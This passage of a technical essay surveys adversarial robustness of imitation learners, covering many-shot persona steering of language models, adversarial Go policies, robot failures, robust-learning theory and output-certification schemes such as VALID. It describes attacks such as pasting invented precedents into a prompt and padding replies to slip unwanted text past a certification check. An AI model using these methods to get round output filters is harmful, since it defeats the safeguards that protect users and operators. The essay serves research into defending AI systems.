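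The mail-order firm faces this problem whenever a letter quotes past decisions. Suppose the context records that the clerk granted 30 of 40 late claims. If all refund rates were equally likely at first, the probability of another refund is 31/42, or 74 per cent. A customer then pastes in 60 invented refunds. If the model treats them as the clerk's decisions, exact Bayesian updating raises the probability to 91/102, or 89 per cent.

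The contexts of Bigelow and colleagues are closer to a real attack. They contain up to 128 questions with the answers that a psychopath, a narcissist or another persona would give, and the test is whether the model goes on answering in character. For Llama-3.1-8B, the log odds of doing so after N examples follow

b + γ × N^(1−α),

where b reflects the persona's prior probability and γ the strength of the evidence. An exact Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have α = 0. The fitted α is positive, which is the slowing accumulation of evidence mentioned earlier.

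This departure from Bayes' rule makes the model harder to corrupt than a Bayesian who finds the first example equally convincing. But the personas still took over within 128 examples, so the model is not safe. Behavior Expectation Bounds, the framework described earlier, also predicts such a takeover for an exact mixture.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The held-out cases differed in how strongly Bigelow and colleagues had pushed the model towards the persona by altering its internal activations, and they fitted the formula to averages over many contexts. The correlation therefore does not show how far an attacker could shift the model with the most effective set of 20 examples.

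### From the average context to the worst

Chlon and colleagues' lowest figure for coin tosses, 0.011 bits, is an average over 512 contexts of 256 tosses each. Before scoring the model, they mixed 1 per cent of the uniform distribution into its predictions, so its excess on a single toss can't be more than about 7.6 bits. Like the averages in the last section, this one is compatible with a large but rare error, here almost 7.6 bits in one context in 700. The average doesn't rule out a list of tosses on which the model fails, and an adversary needs only one such list among the 2²⁵⁶ possible lists of 256 tosses.

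Chlon and colleagues also report a worst case for small networks they trained only on coin tosses. Over 200 tosses, the excess averaged over orders was about 0.002 bits per toss. For the worst order they sampled, it was between 0.005 and 0.01 bits per toss, or at most 2 bits in total. This is reassuring about shuffled coin tosses, but they sampled the orders at random rather than searching for the most damaging one.

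The uniform share gives a weak guarantee for every context. If a predictor spreads a share λ of its probability evenly over m possible answers, each answer has a probability of at least λ/m, so the loss on any answer is at most log(m/λ). For four answers and a share of 1 per cent, the bound is 8.6 bits. But the share also raises the probability of answers that the clerk would never give. If disclosing an address is one of the four answers, its probability is at least 0.25 per cent on every letter.

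A better argument about the worst context would start from how the network computes its prediction. For coin tosses, an exact Bayesian needs only the number of heads and the length of the list. If a network's prediction also depended only on these two numbers, the 2²⁵⁶ lists of 256 tosses would reduce to 257 cases, few enough to check individually. Chlon and colleagues found some evidence for this in Qwen2.5-7B. They could read both numbers almost perfectly from the model's internal activations. When they copied the relevant part of these activations from one context into another, more than 80 per cent of the difference between the model's two predictions carried over.

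But the same model's predictions also change with the order of the tosses, so they depend on more than those two numbers. Near-exact predictions also don't prove that a network has learned a general procedure. Grau-Moya and colleagues' Transformers almost matched an exact mixture at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer sequences. For the clerk's letters, nobody knows of a short summary like the count of heads, so there is no list of 257 cases to check.

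## How do trained imitators behave on inputs chosen to make them fail?

Researchers can't test a network on every input, so they search for inputs on which it fails. The failure rates they publish are lower bounds on the worst case, because a better search may find failures even where an earlier one found none.

It also matters whether an ideal Bayesian predictor with the same training data would fail in the same way. The sixty invented refunds would mislead an exact mixture too, so they are an example of steering by evidence. A network that changes its answer because of something that carries no information about the demonstrator is making an error that the ideal predictor would not make.

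### Small changes to pictures

An image classifier is a simple imitator. It trains on pictures that people have labelled and learns to give the labels they would give. In the standard test of robustness, an attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by so little that people still see the same picture. On a scale from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and 4 steps for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

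*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary networks with all 186 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to withstand such changes. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly.

| Test | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures | Most robust network, unaltered pictures | Most robust network, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
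| CIFAR-100 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

Before any attack, the most robust ImageNet network mislabels about one more picture in every eight than the best ordinary network does. The attack then makes it mislabel about a fifth of the pictures it had labeled correctly. Part of the gap before the attack comes from differences in design, since robust ImageNet networks are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so better results may be possible now. But RobustBench uses a fixed set of four attack methods, and a stronger attack could lower the figures in the last column further.

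The figures also hold for only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted the worst result over all the attacks, the models' accuracy on the pictures fell below random guessing.

None of this looks like steering. A change that people don't notice is no evidence that they would choose a different label.

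### Pictures that split the classifiers

A classifier can resist small changes to a picture and still disagree with people about more unusual pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently give it different labels. They used four classifiers in all, and 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.0 to 86.8 per cent for the majority choice of the other participants.

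In the first result, the average over the four had to be about 50 per cent, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture and so exactly one of them agreed with any given person. The more informative finding is that no classifier did noticeably better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to generate the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3 per cent of the same judgements.

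All four original classifiers had learned from the same photographs, and two predictors with the same data can't both be justified in being nearly certain of opposite labels. The computer-generated pictures did not always look natural, so a sensible posterior would not have been confident about them.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself rather than by imitating people. It is relevant here because its ordinary play is superhuman, so its failures can't be due to a general lack of skill.

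*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported some of the first results, including an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. The adversary lost to amateurs. KataGo misevaluated large groups of stones that form a ring, and according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it kept predicting a win with high confidence many moves after it had irreversibly lost.

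*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training games. In each of nine rounds, the researchers had an adversary look for weaknesses in another copy of KataGo, then trained that copy against it. They also built a program around a vision transformer, in case the older type of network caused the problem.

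Training protected the programs against the attacks they had trained on. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, and after each of the nine rounds the program usually beat the adversary it had just trained against. But new adversaries beat all three defences. The table gives their results, with search measured in visits, the steps of KataGo's look-ahead before each move. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by FAR.AI, the institute behind it.

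| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Exploits a weakness unrelated to rings | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Exploits rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | Exploits larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
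| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91 per cent of its games took 6 per cent as much computation to train as the program it beat, and the one that won 81 per cent took less than 5 per cent. The mail-order firm might find that retraining on a known hostile letter stops that letter but not the next variant.

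An adversary's strange moves could be evidence that it is a weak player, but not that a doomed group of stones is safe. The board and the rules determine whether the group is safe, and Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to recognise the danger. The weakness unrelated to rings is even harder to justify, because it involves a rule against repeating an earlier position, and the network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

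*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combined transformer blocks with conventional ones. In 720 games against the original adversary, it defended better than a conventional network. This improvement may not extend to new adversaries, because KataGo's earlier training had taught it to beat a fixed adversary but left it vulnerable to a new one.

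The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began using transformer networks for self-play in August. According to its website, they are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure strength in ordinary play. The vision transformer's defeat in 2024 is a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the weakness.

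*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from a card game, that agents of similar strength can differ in robustness. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to beat them. The researchers trained only one such opponent per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### How much deliberate choice adds

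*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares deliberate and random interference in Leduc, a small version of poker. Some of a player's legal actions were blocked in about 65 game situations. The player's score fell to −2.32 when an adversary had learned which situations to target, and to −1.03 when the same number of situations were chosen at random.

Blocking actions changes the game itself, so this is only an analogy for a hostile letter. The ratio would probably be much larger for letters, because Leduc has so few situations that random interference will often hit an important one. Random letters would almost never hit a flaw that affects one letter in a trillion.

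### Robots with a moved camera

Robot policies trained on demonstrations are imitators in the full sense. Researchers have measured their failures most thoroughly under unusual conditions, rather than under conditions chosen to cause the most damage. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took simulated tasks, such as moving objects, and varied seven conditions, including the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instructions. In the worst cases, modest changes reduced success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent.

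Later policies do better. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks and, with no further training, in 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered ones. For *ΔWAM* (2026), the figures are 98.2 and 87.8 per cent. The failure rate on altered tasks is still about six times the standard rate for *RoboSeed* and seven times for *ΔWAM*.

The averages also combine very different success rates. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3 per cent of tasks under altered lighting, but in only 69.7 per cent with a moved camera and 66.0 per cent with a different starting pose. *ΔWAM* reached 96.2 per cent with a different starting pose, but only 60.9 per cent with a moved camera. For *Leap-VLA* (2026), success fell from 80.4 per cent at the lowest of five difficulty levels to 53.3 per cent at the highest.

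An opponent who could choose only the type of change would reduce *ΔWAM*'s success rate from 87.8 to at most 60.9 per cent by moving the camera. An opponent who could also choose the camera's exact position could probably reduce it further.

A human demonstrator would still reach for the same cup if the camera moved. But if the camera never moved during the demonstrations, they fit two rules equally well, one that moves the arm towards the cup and one that moves it towards a certain part of the picture. A Bayesian imitator would give some weight to both rules and become unsure once the camera moved. A trained policy's failure after such a move may therefore come from missing data rather than bad inference. The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues would ask for help when it became unsure, while an ordinary policy would act anyway.

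*LIBERO-Plus* found that rewording instructions hardly affected policies because they tended to ignore the instructions completely. The success rates on reworded instructions in *ΔWAM* (91.2 per cent) and *RoboSeed* (83.9 per cent) are therefore weak evidence that either policy understands its instructions. *RoboSeed* includes a similar warning about its own figure.

### Language models and added text

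Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models to classify texts, for example as spam or as positive film reviews. They then used automated searches to look for a short addition that would make a model misclassify a text it had classified correctly. The additions didn't change the right answer. For tasks whose design didn't guarantee this, the researchers confirmed it by hand on a sample.

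On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, which had 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion. The smallest model had classified at least 86 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly, so its vulnerability would have been hard to predict from its ordinary accuracy. These errors don't look like steering either, because a whole review contains far more evidence about the reviewer's opinion than a short addition that leaves that opinion unchanged.

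Language models can also fail by steering. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, example answers led a model to adopt a persona. Better inference should make a model less sensitive to irrelevant additions, but it could make the model adopt a persona more quickly.

The models that Howe and colleagues attacked had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were classification tasks, so the failure rates can't be applied to current commercial models that write whole replies. The comparisons between model sizes are more useful.

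### Larger models and more computation

Image classifiers have become more robust as they have grown larger. In tests that Reznik and colleagues report, a robust ImageNet classifier with 44.5 million parameters labelled 42.2 per cent of altered pictures correctly, and one with 196.5 million labelled 62.3 per cent correctly. The attack overturned 41 per cent of the smaller classifier's correct answers and 22 per cent of the larger one's. The larger network also had a different design and was trained for longer, so its size doesn't account for all of the improvement.

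The evidence for language models is more mixed. Larger models resisted attacks much better on film reviews, but on the spam task the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one more than 50 times smaller. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference. Howe and colleagues also cite research in which attacks that fill the context with examples often worked better on larger models with longer context windows. We would expect this if larger models make better use of the evidence they read.

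Training on attacks helps models of every size resist them. Larger models need fewer examples to learn a defence, but more computation. At all the sizes tested, if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker's success rate rose. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think, extrapolating beyond the models they tested, that defence might eventually need less computation than attack.

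Searching more before each move has clearly helped Go programs against a given adversary. Sixteen times as much search cut one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 KataGo from 65 to 27 per cent, and eight times as much cut another's against the nine-round program from 81 to 4 per cent. But another adversary still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search KataGo needs to be superhuman. In the card game, the researchers also credit search with making an agent harder to exploit than an equally strong opponent.

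Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that giving language models more computation when they answer can reliably make them more robust. The Go figures may not show how much the firm's assistant would benefit, because a Go program can use the rules to work out exactly what position each move leads to. The assistant has no such rules for predicting the clerk, so it would have to check its draft against its own model of him, which may contain the same flaw as the draft.

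## Is robustness limited by data, by computation, or by neither?

Tests like these measure how often networks fail, but don't explain why. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known method produces classifiers that attackers can fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the search takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. The first seems unlikely for pictures, because people appear to classify them robustly and with few errors.

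Most theorems about the other three use the same setting. A classifier gives each input one of two labels, but an attacker may first change the input within a set limit. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted change makes the classifier give a label other than the original input's correct one.

### Sixteen examples instead of one

Suppose d numbers describe each letter, and the firm sorts letters into claims to grant and claims to refuse. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, each number is the sum of a typical value and random noise from a bell curve. The typical values for the two labels are equal in size, about 1 on average, and opposite in sign. If the noise is at most of the order of d to the power 1/4, one labelled example is enough to bring the ordinary error down to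 1 per cent. To withstand changes of up to ε in every number, the number of examples needed lies between

c × ε² × √d / log d and c′ × ε² × √d,

where c and c′ are constants. (The proof of the upper limit covers ε up to 1/4.)

For d = 10,000, √d is 100 and √d / log d is about 11, but the constants matter too. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the ordinary error after one example is below one in ten thousand, because 10,000 weak clues add up. If an attacker can change each number by 1, no method does better than a coin toss after one example. A Bayesian who knows everything about the model except the typical values needs about 16 examples to reach a robust error of 1 per cent. Someone who also knew the typical values would hardly ever err under this attack, so a robust classifier exists.

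In the proof, the Bayesian has an estimate of each typical value after a few examples. It predicts that new letters with one label will be centred on these estimates, and letters with the other label on their negatives. If every estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can cancel them all. Letters with the two labels then look exactly alike on average, so no classifier can separate them. In the example, the largest of the 10,000 estimates after one letter is typically about 0.8, less than the attacker's limit of 1. More examples help because some estimates grow too large to cancel.

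This argument holds however much computing power the learner has, so it applies to an exact Bayes mixture with frozen weights as well as to a network. But it depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose numbers are all +1 or −1. If the attacker can change each number by less than 1, rounding undoes the attack, and one example is again enough. Text also consists of separate symbols, but an attacker on text replaces whole symbols. A spelling checker can undo some of these changes, but not when one ordinary word replaces another.

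Experiments suggest that data can limit robustness. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network against attacks on CIFAR-10 until it withstood them on all its training pictures. It labelled about 87 per cent of new pictures correctly, but only 47 per cent when they were attacked, so much of its robustness did not extend to pictures it had not seen. Later networks do much better on this test, as the last section showed.

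The same gap appears when a model learns from examples in its context. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that ordinary prediction can need only one example to come within a fixed distance of its best possible error, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples to come within the same distance of its own best. In the artificial tasks of *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), the number of extra examples grew with the square of the permitted change, as in the Gaussian model. Larger models needed fewer extra examples. For a change of size 1, the fitted number fell by about 44%, from about 1,195 to 675, as the model's capacity rose sixteenfold, from 16 to 256.

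### Three flawed models and a vote

A learner may also fail because it has to choose a single model from its class. The usual measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "grant any claim below a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any one claim either way, but no such rule grants the larger of two claims and refuses the smaller. In ordinary learning of yes-or-no labels, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and a learner can succeed by choosing the member with the fewest errors on the data.

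Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this method can fail when there is an attacker, even with a VC dimension of 1. A small version of their construction has 300 possible letters. The clerk and every model in the class grant all 300, but each model has 100 flaws, which are altered versions of these letters that it refuses. No two models share a flaw.

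Suppose customers use only 200 of the letters, and the firm has seen 100 of these. It can choose a model with no flaws near the letters it has seen, but the model's 100 flaws must then lie near the 200 letters it hasn't seen. About half of the flaws will be near letters that customers use, so an attacker can fool the model on about a quarter of the letters customers use. One model in the class has all its flaws near letters that nobody uses, but the firm can't tell which. Montasser and colleagues combine larger and larger versions of this example into one class on which any such learner fails, however much data it has.

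A majority vote of any three models solves the problem. At most one of them is wrong about any given input, so the vote is always right, although no single model in the class makes the same predictions. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever changes the attacker may make, if the learner can use predictors outside the class. Their method trains models on small parts of the data and combines them by majority vote until the vote is right on every permitted alteration of every training example.

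The number of examples this takes may grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although for linear classifiers it grows roughly with the square of that dimension. The method also has to check every alteration, and there may be infinitely many, so the theorem does not show that robust learning is feasible in practice.

A Bayes mixture also predicts with an average over its class, and that average need not belong to the class. The same averaging protects the mixture against deceptive components that err on different letters. Developers who train one network select a single member of their class. But a large network may be able to represent such an average internally, so the theorem does not prove that training one network must fail.

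### Easy to learn, hard to learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues argue that data are probably not the main obstacle. If one of a finite number of candidate classifiers is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed to find one with a small robust error is about

constant × ln(number of candidates) / accepted robust error.

With 2²⁰ candidates and an accepted error of 1 per cent, this is about 1,400 times the constant. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, it is only about 700,000 times the constant. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' gap of √d, which is small by this standard. But the learner has to test every candidate against every permitted change to the examples, which is infeasible for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

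Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task and prove that no statistical-query algorithm can solve it efficiently. These algorithms cannot access individual examples. They can only request averages over the data, such as the share of granted claims that mention a receipt, and each answer is correct to within a set tolerance. Most standard learning methods work this way or can be made to. They include stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, because each of its steps follows an estimate of an average over the data.

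Such algorithms fail only when the averages are nearly the same for both labels. Suppose a number is −1 or +1 with equal probability for one label, and −1.73, 0 or 1.73 with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the other. In both cases the average is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for a standard bell curve. Anyone who looks at the number itself can still tell the labels apart robustly, because the two sets of values are at least 0.7 apart.

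The full construction uses more values, so that more of these averages match, and adds a little noise. It hides such patterns in a few directions of a d-dimensional space and fills the other directions with Gaussian noise. A query gets almost the same answer for both labels unless it tests nearly the right directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices of directions, and each query can rule out only a tiny share of them.

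Finally, Bubeck and colleagues add one more number to each input, 0 for one label and a small ρ for the other. This number alone reveals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. An attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference, so a robust classifier has to use the hidden directions. A number of examples proportional to d contains enough information to find them, but a statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of d, even if each answer is extremely precise.

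The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about computation, but the task is artificial. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every kind of algorithm but can't prove it. They call the case of natural data the most important open question. In practice, a network may learn a clue that, like the extra number, is easy to find and easy to erase, and ignore sturdier clues that are harder to find.

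### When ordinary training aims at the wrong target

A network may also learn the fragile clue because that clue really does improve its predictions on unaltered inputs. In Kumano's setting, the best classifier gives each independent clue the weight

average / (variance + τ),

where τ is zero if there is no attacker and grows with the size of the permitted change. Suppose one clue averages ±1 with a variance of 1, and a second averages ±0.1 with a variance of 0.01. If an attacker can move the pair of numbers by a total distance of about 0.51, τ is 1.

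| Classifier | Weights | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered inputs | 1 and 10 | 8% | 99% |
| Best under attack | 0.50 and 0.10 | 15% | 31% |

The first classifier relies heavily on the second clue, which is precise but so small that the attacker easily reverses it. Training on unaltered inputs leads toward this classifier, and more data only brings the result closer to it.

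Kumano proves a general version for linear transformers (a simplified form of the Transformer) that learn each new task from unaltered examples in the context. If developers train a deep enough model against attacks on many tasks, its robust error on new tasks approaches the lowest possible value as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. Ordinary training does not achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the relevant clues are all equally noisy. The training objective is the limiting factor here, so this case fits the explanation in Bubeck and colleagues' list that nobody had yet found or used the right method.

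In experiments with more realistic Transformers that sorted pictures into two classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent on one data set and from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent on another. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 3.4 and 10.4 percentage points respectively. The theorem assumes that all tasks share the same underlying means and variances, and that the attacker changes only the final input, not the examples. Kumano also reports that AI tools supplied critical parts of the proofs, which Kumano then checked.

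### An attacker with limited computing power

Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. Most proofs of robustness rule out the existence of any harmful change to an input, but in practice it may be enough that nobody can find one. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier for which harmful changes exist but are computationally infeasible to find.

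The construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool and attaches a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short code that is easy to check but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, infeasible to forge without a secret key. The new classifier reports tampering if the signature is invalid and otherwise returns the old classifier's label. An attacker with unlimited computing power can alter the input and try every possible signature until one fits, which could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts for a 100-bit signature. An attacker with realistic computing power can't do this, so their success rate is hardly higher than the old classifier's ordinary error rate.

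Each input must also include the public key for checking its signature, and an attacker might replace that key with his own. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. Their second construction is for classifiers that must always give a label. Attackers with unlimited computing power succeed against it about half the time, while those with realistic computing power almost never do. Conversely, they prove that such a gap can exist only if some problems are hard to solve on average but have solutions that are easy to check.

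It is not known whether natural tasks such as recognising pictures have such a gap, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. The construction would help the mail-order firm only against somebody who alters a customer's letter in transit. A fraudster who writes the whole letter faces no limit on changes, so he can choose a key and sign the letter himself.

### From small changes to any letter

The limit on the attacker's changes matters for almost every result in this section. Montasser and colleagues show that if the attacker may replace any input with any other, the classifier can do no better than give every input the same label. This is because the right label is still that of the original input, which the classifier never sees. A single example may be enough to learn which label to give, but learning is this easy only because the standard has become useless. If a fraudster swaps a genuine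 claim for a forged one, the firm wants the clerk's answer to the forged claim, whereas under this standard the right answer is the one for the genuine claim.

Another definition, which Garg and colleagues also discuss, counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the right answer to the altered input. This is the better standard for prompts, but if the attacker can make unlimited changes, a single letter that the assistant answers wrongly makes its robust error 100 per cent, because the attacker can always send that letter. The assistant would have to match the clerk on every possible letter, including kinds that never occur in the file. No amount of data from the usual customers guarantees such a match without strong assumptions about how the clerk's answers to familiar letters determine his answers to unfamiliar ones.

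The negative results transfer more easily, since someone who can write any input can also make small changes to one. But they too concern particular artificial data, and nobody has shown that the clerk's letters resemble data from the Gaussian model or data with hidden directions.

Some recent theory does address text. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that append material to a context, again in a simplified Transformer. Its bound on the robust error depends on the ratio of the square root of the attack's length in use to its length in training. Training on additions about 10 units long could therefore give a bound of the same order against additions of 100 units, which would save much computation. The theorem still limits what each unit can contain.

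For prompts with no such limit, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models accept harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a related impossibility result for defences that change prompts smoothly and keep the model useful.

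Tests of small changes can also mislead in practice. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates performance against the worst permitted attack from stability, meaning how little a model's output changes when the input changes slightly. An assistant that disclosed an address in reply to every letter would be perfectly stable, so a test of stability alone would not detect the problem.

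### What the ideal mixture needs

A Bayes mixture that keeps learning doesn't need a list of permitted changes. Suppose an attacker alters every letter, and the clerk, who isn't fooled, answers each one. If a component with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ always predicts his answers with certainty, the mixture can give the clerk's answer a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, because each time uses at least one bit of its 20-bit allowance. The mixture learns to resist the attack from the altered letters and the clerk's answers, much as a network learns from attacks that its developers generate for training.

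If the clerk stops answering, the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the mixture too. If he keeps answering, the mixture would need few answers to find the hidden directions in the task of Bubeck and colleagues, because with equal weights on all the candidate sets of directions, its allowance is at most proportional to d. But it has to update the weight of every candidate after every answer, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with a power of d, so an imitator running on a real computer can't do the updates.

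## Which guarantees can hold for every prompt?

Nobody can test a trained assistant on every possible letter, but the firm can put a check between the assistant and the customer. If the check caps each reply's probability at a level that doesn't depend on the letter, the cap holds for hostile letters too.

A Bayes mixture lacks such a limit, because dominance puts a floor under the clerk's answers and no ceiling on others. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, reverse the inequality:

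p(y | x) ≤ 2^b × safe(y | x), for every reply y,

where x is the prompt, p is the system in use, safe is a model that somebody has reason to trust, and b is a number of bits. Adding up both sides over any set of replies shows that the system produces something in that set with at most 2^b times the safe model's probability. They use this to limit copying. For each copyrighted work, the safe model is one that never saw the work in training. If it would reproduce a certain poem with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and b is 20, the system reproduces it with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁸⁰.

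To build such a system, developers can divide the data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each part. Every work is then absent from at least one model's training data. For each output, the system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the lower probabilities add up to 1/4 before rescaling, no output becomes more than four times as likely as it is under either model, so b is 2. The cautious imitator described earlier also uses the lowest probability that any of several models gives, but instead of rescaling, it makes a query with the leftover probability.

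Rescaling is risky when the models hardly overlap. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that, with some training methods, the combined model reproduces a work word for word when the prompt only describes its ideas. (He is not the Michael Cohen who designed the cautious imitator.) It could happen this way if one model gives a text with certainty and the other spreads its probability evenly over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, including that one. Their overlap is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, all of it on that one text, so rescaling makes the text certain. The inequality still holds, but it is useless because b is 1,000. Two later methods adapt the idea and avoid this problem by abstaining when too few drafts pass.

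### A guide that never sees the letter

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to keep a commercial assistant on its subject whatever people write to it. Their method, VALID, has four steps:

1. A large language model, L, reads the prompt x and drafts a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. A small guide model, G, gives the draft a probability G(y). Its developers trained it only on permitted text, and it doesn't see the prompt.
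3. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most k × N, the system returns the draft. Otherwise, L drafts another reply.
4. After T rejected drafts, the system abstains.

The bound follows from the third step. In any one round, the system can return y only if L drafts it, which has probability L(y | x), and only if the draft passes the check. A passing draft satisfies L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance of returning y in that round is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it is zero if y fails the check. With at most T rounds,

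probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can break the bound.

Suppose k is 3, T is 1 and an unwanted reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 2⁻⁶ under the guide. Then G(y) is 2⁻¹²⁰, the factor 2^(kN) is 2⁶⁰, and the system returns this reply with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. A letter that makes L certain to write the reply doesn't help the attacker, because the ratio is then 2¹²⁰ and the check always rejects it. To get the reply past the check, he needs a letter that lowers L's probability of writing it to 2⁻⁶⁰ or less.

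### Many ways to say the same thing

The bound limits the probability of each exact reply, but someone who wants an address doesn't care how the assistant words it. Suppose there are eight interchangeable choices for each of the 20 tokens, and the guide gives each choice a probability of 2⁻⁶. There are then 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, unwanted replies. If a letter makes L choose evenly among them, each has a probability of exactly 2⁻⁶⁰, which is within its bound. They all pass the check, so the system gives an unwanted reply every time.

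Adding up the bounds for every reply in a set gives a bound for the set. For replies of 20 tokens, this total is 2⁶⁰ times the probability that the guide assigns to the set, so the bound is useful only if that probability is well below 2⁻⁶⁰. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable in practice, because the number of unwanted replies grows exponentially with their length and nobody can describe the set precisely. They instead certify the worst single reply in a finite sample of unwanted texts.

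Even for one known prompt, the total probability of harmful replies is infeasible to calculate exactly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore computes upper and lower bounds on it. The simplest way is to sample replies. If none of 1,000 is harmful, a 99 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.5 per cent. The paper's own method steers the model towards harmful text to find a lower bound above zero. Such bounds cover all harmful replies together, but each prompt needs its own bounds.

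VALID's limit also grows with the length of the reply, so harmless padding can make room for an unwanted sentence. Suppose the clerk's letters open with standard courtesies, and the guide gives each of their tokens a probability of one half. Each such token raises the limit by 3 bits and uses at most one of them, so thirty tokens leave the 60 extra bits that the 20-token reply needs. The bound for the padded reply is 2¹⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹⁵⁰ = 1, so L can write it with certainty and still pass. A customer could try this by asking the assistant to begin with its usual opening. Emde and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which the prompt tells L to repeat a string to which the guide gives a high probability. They point out that the attacker sees only whether the system rejects a reply, not the guide's probabilities.

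### What VALID costs in rejected answers

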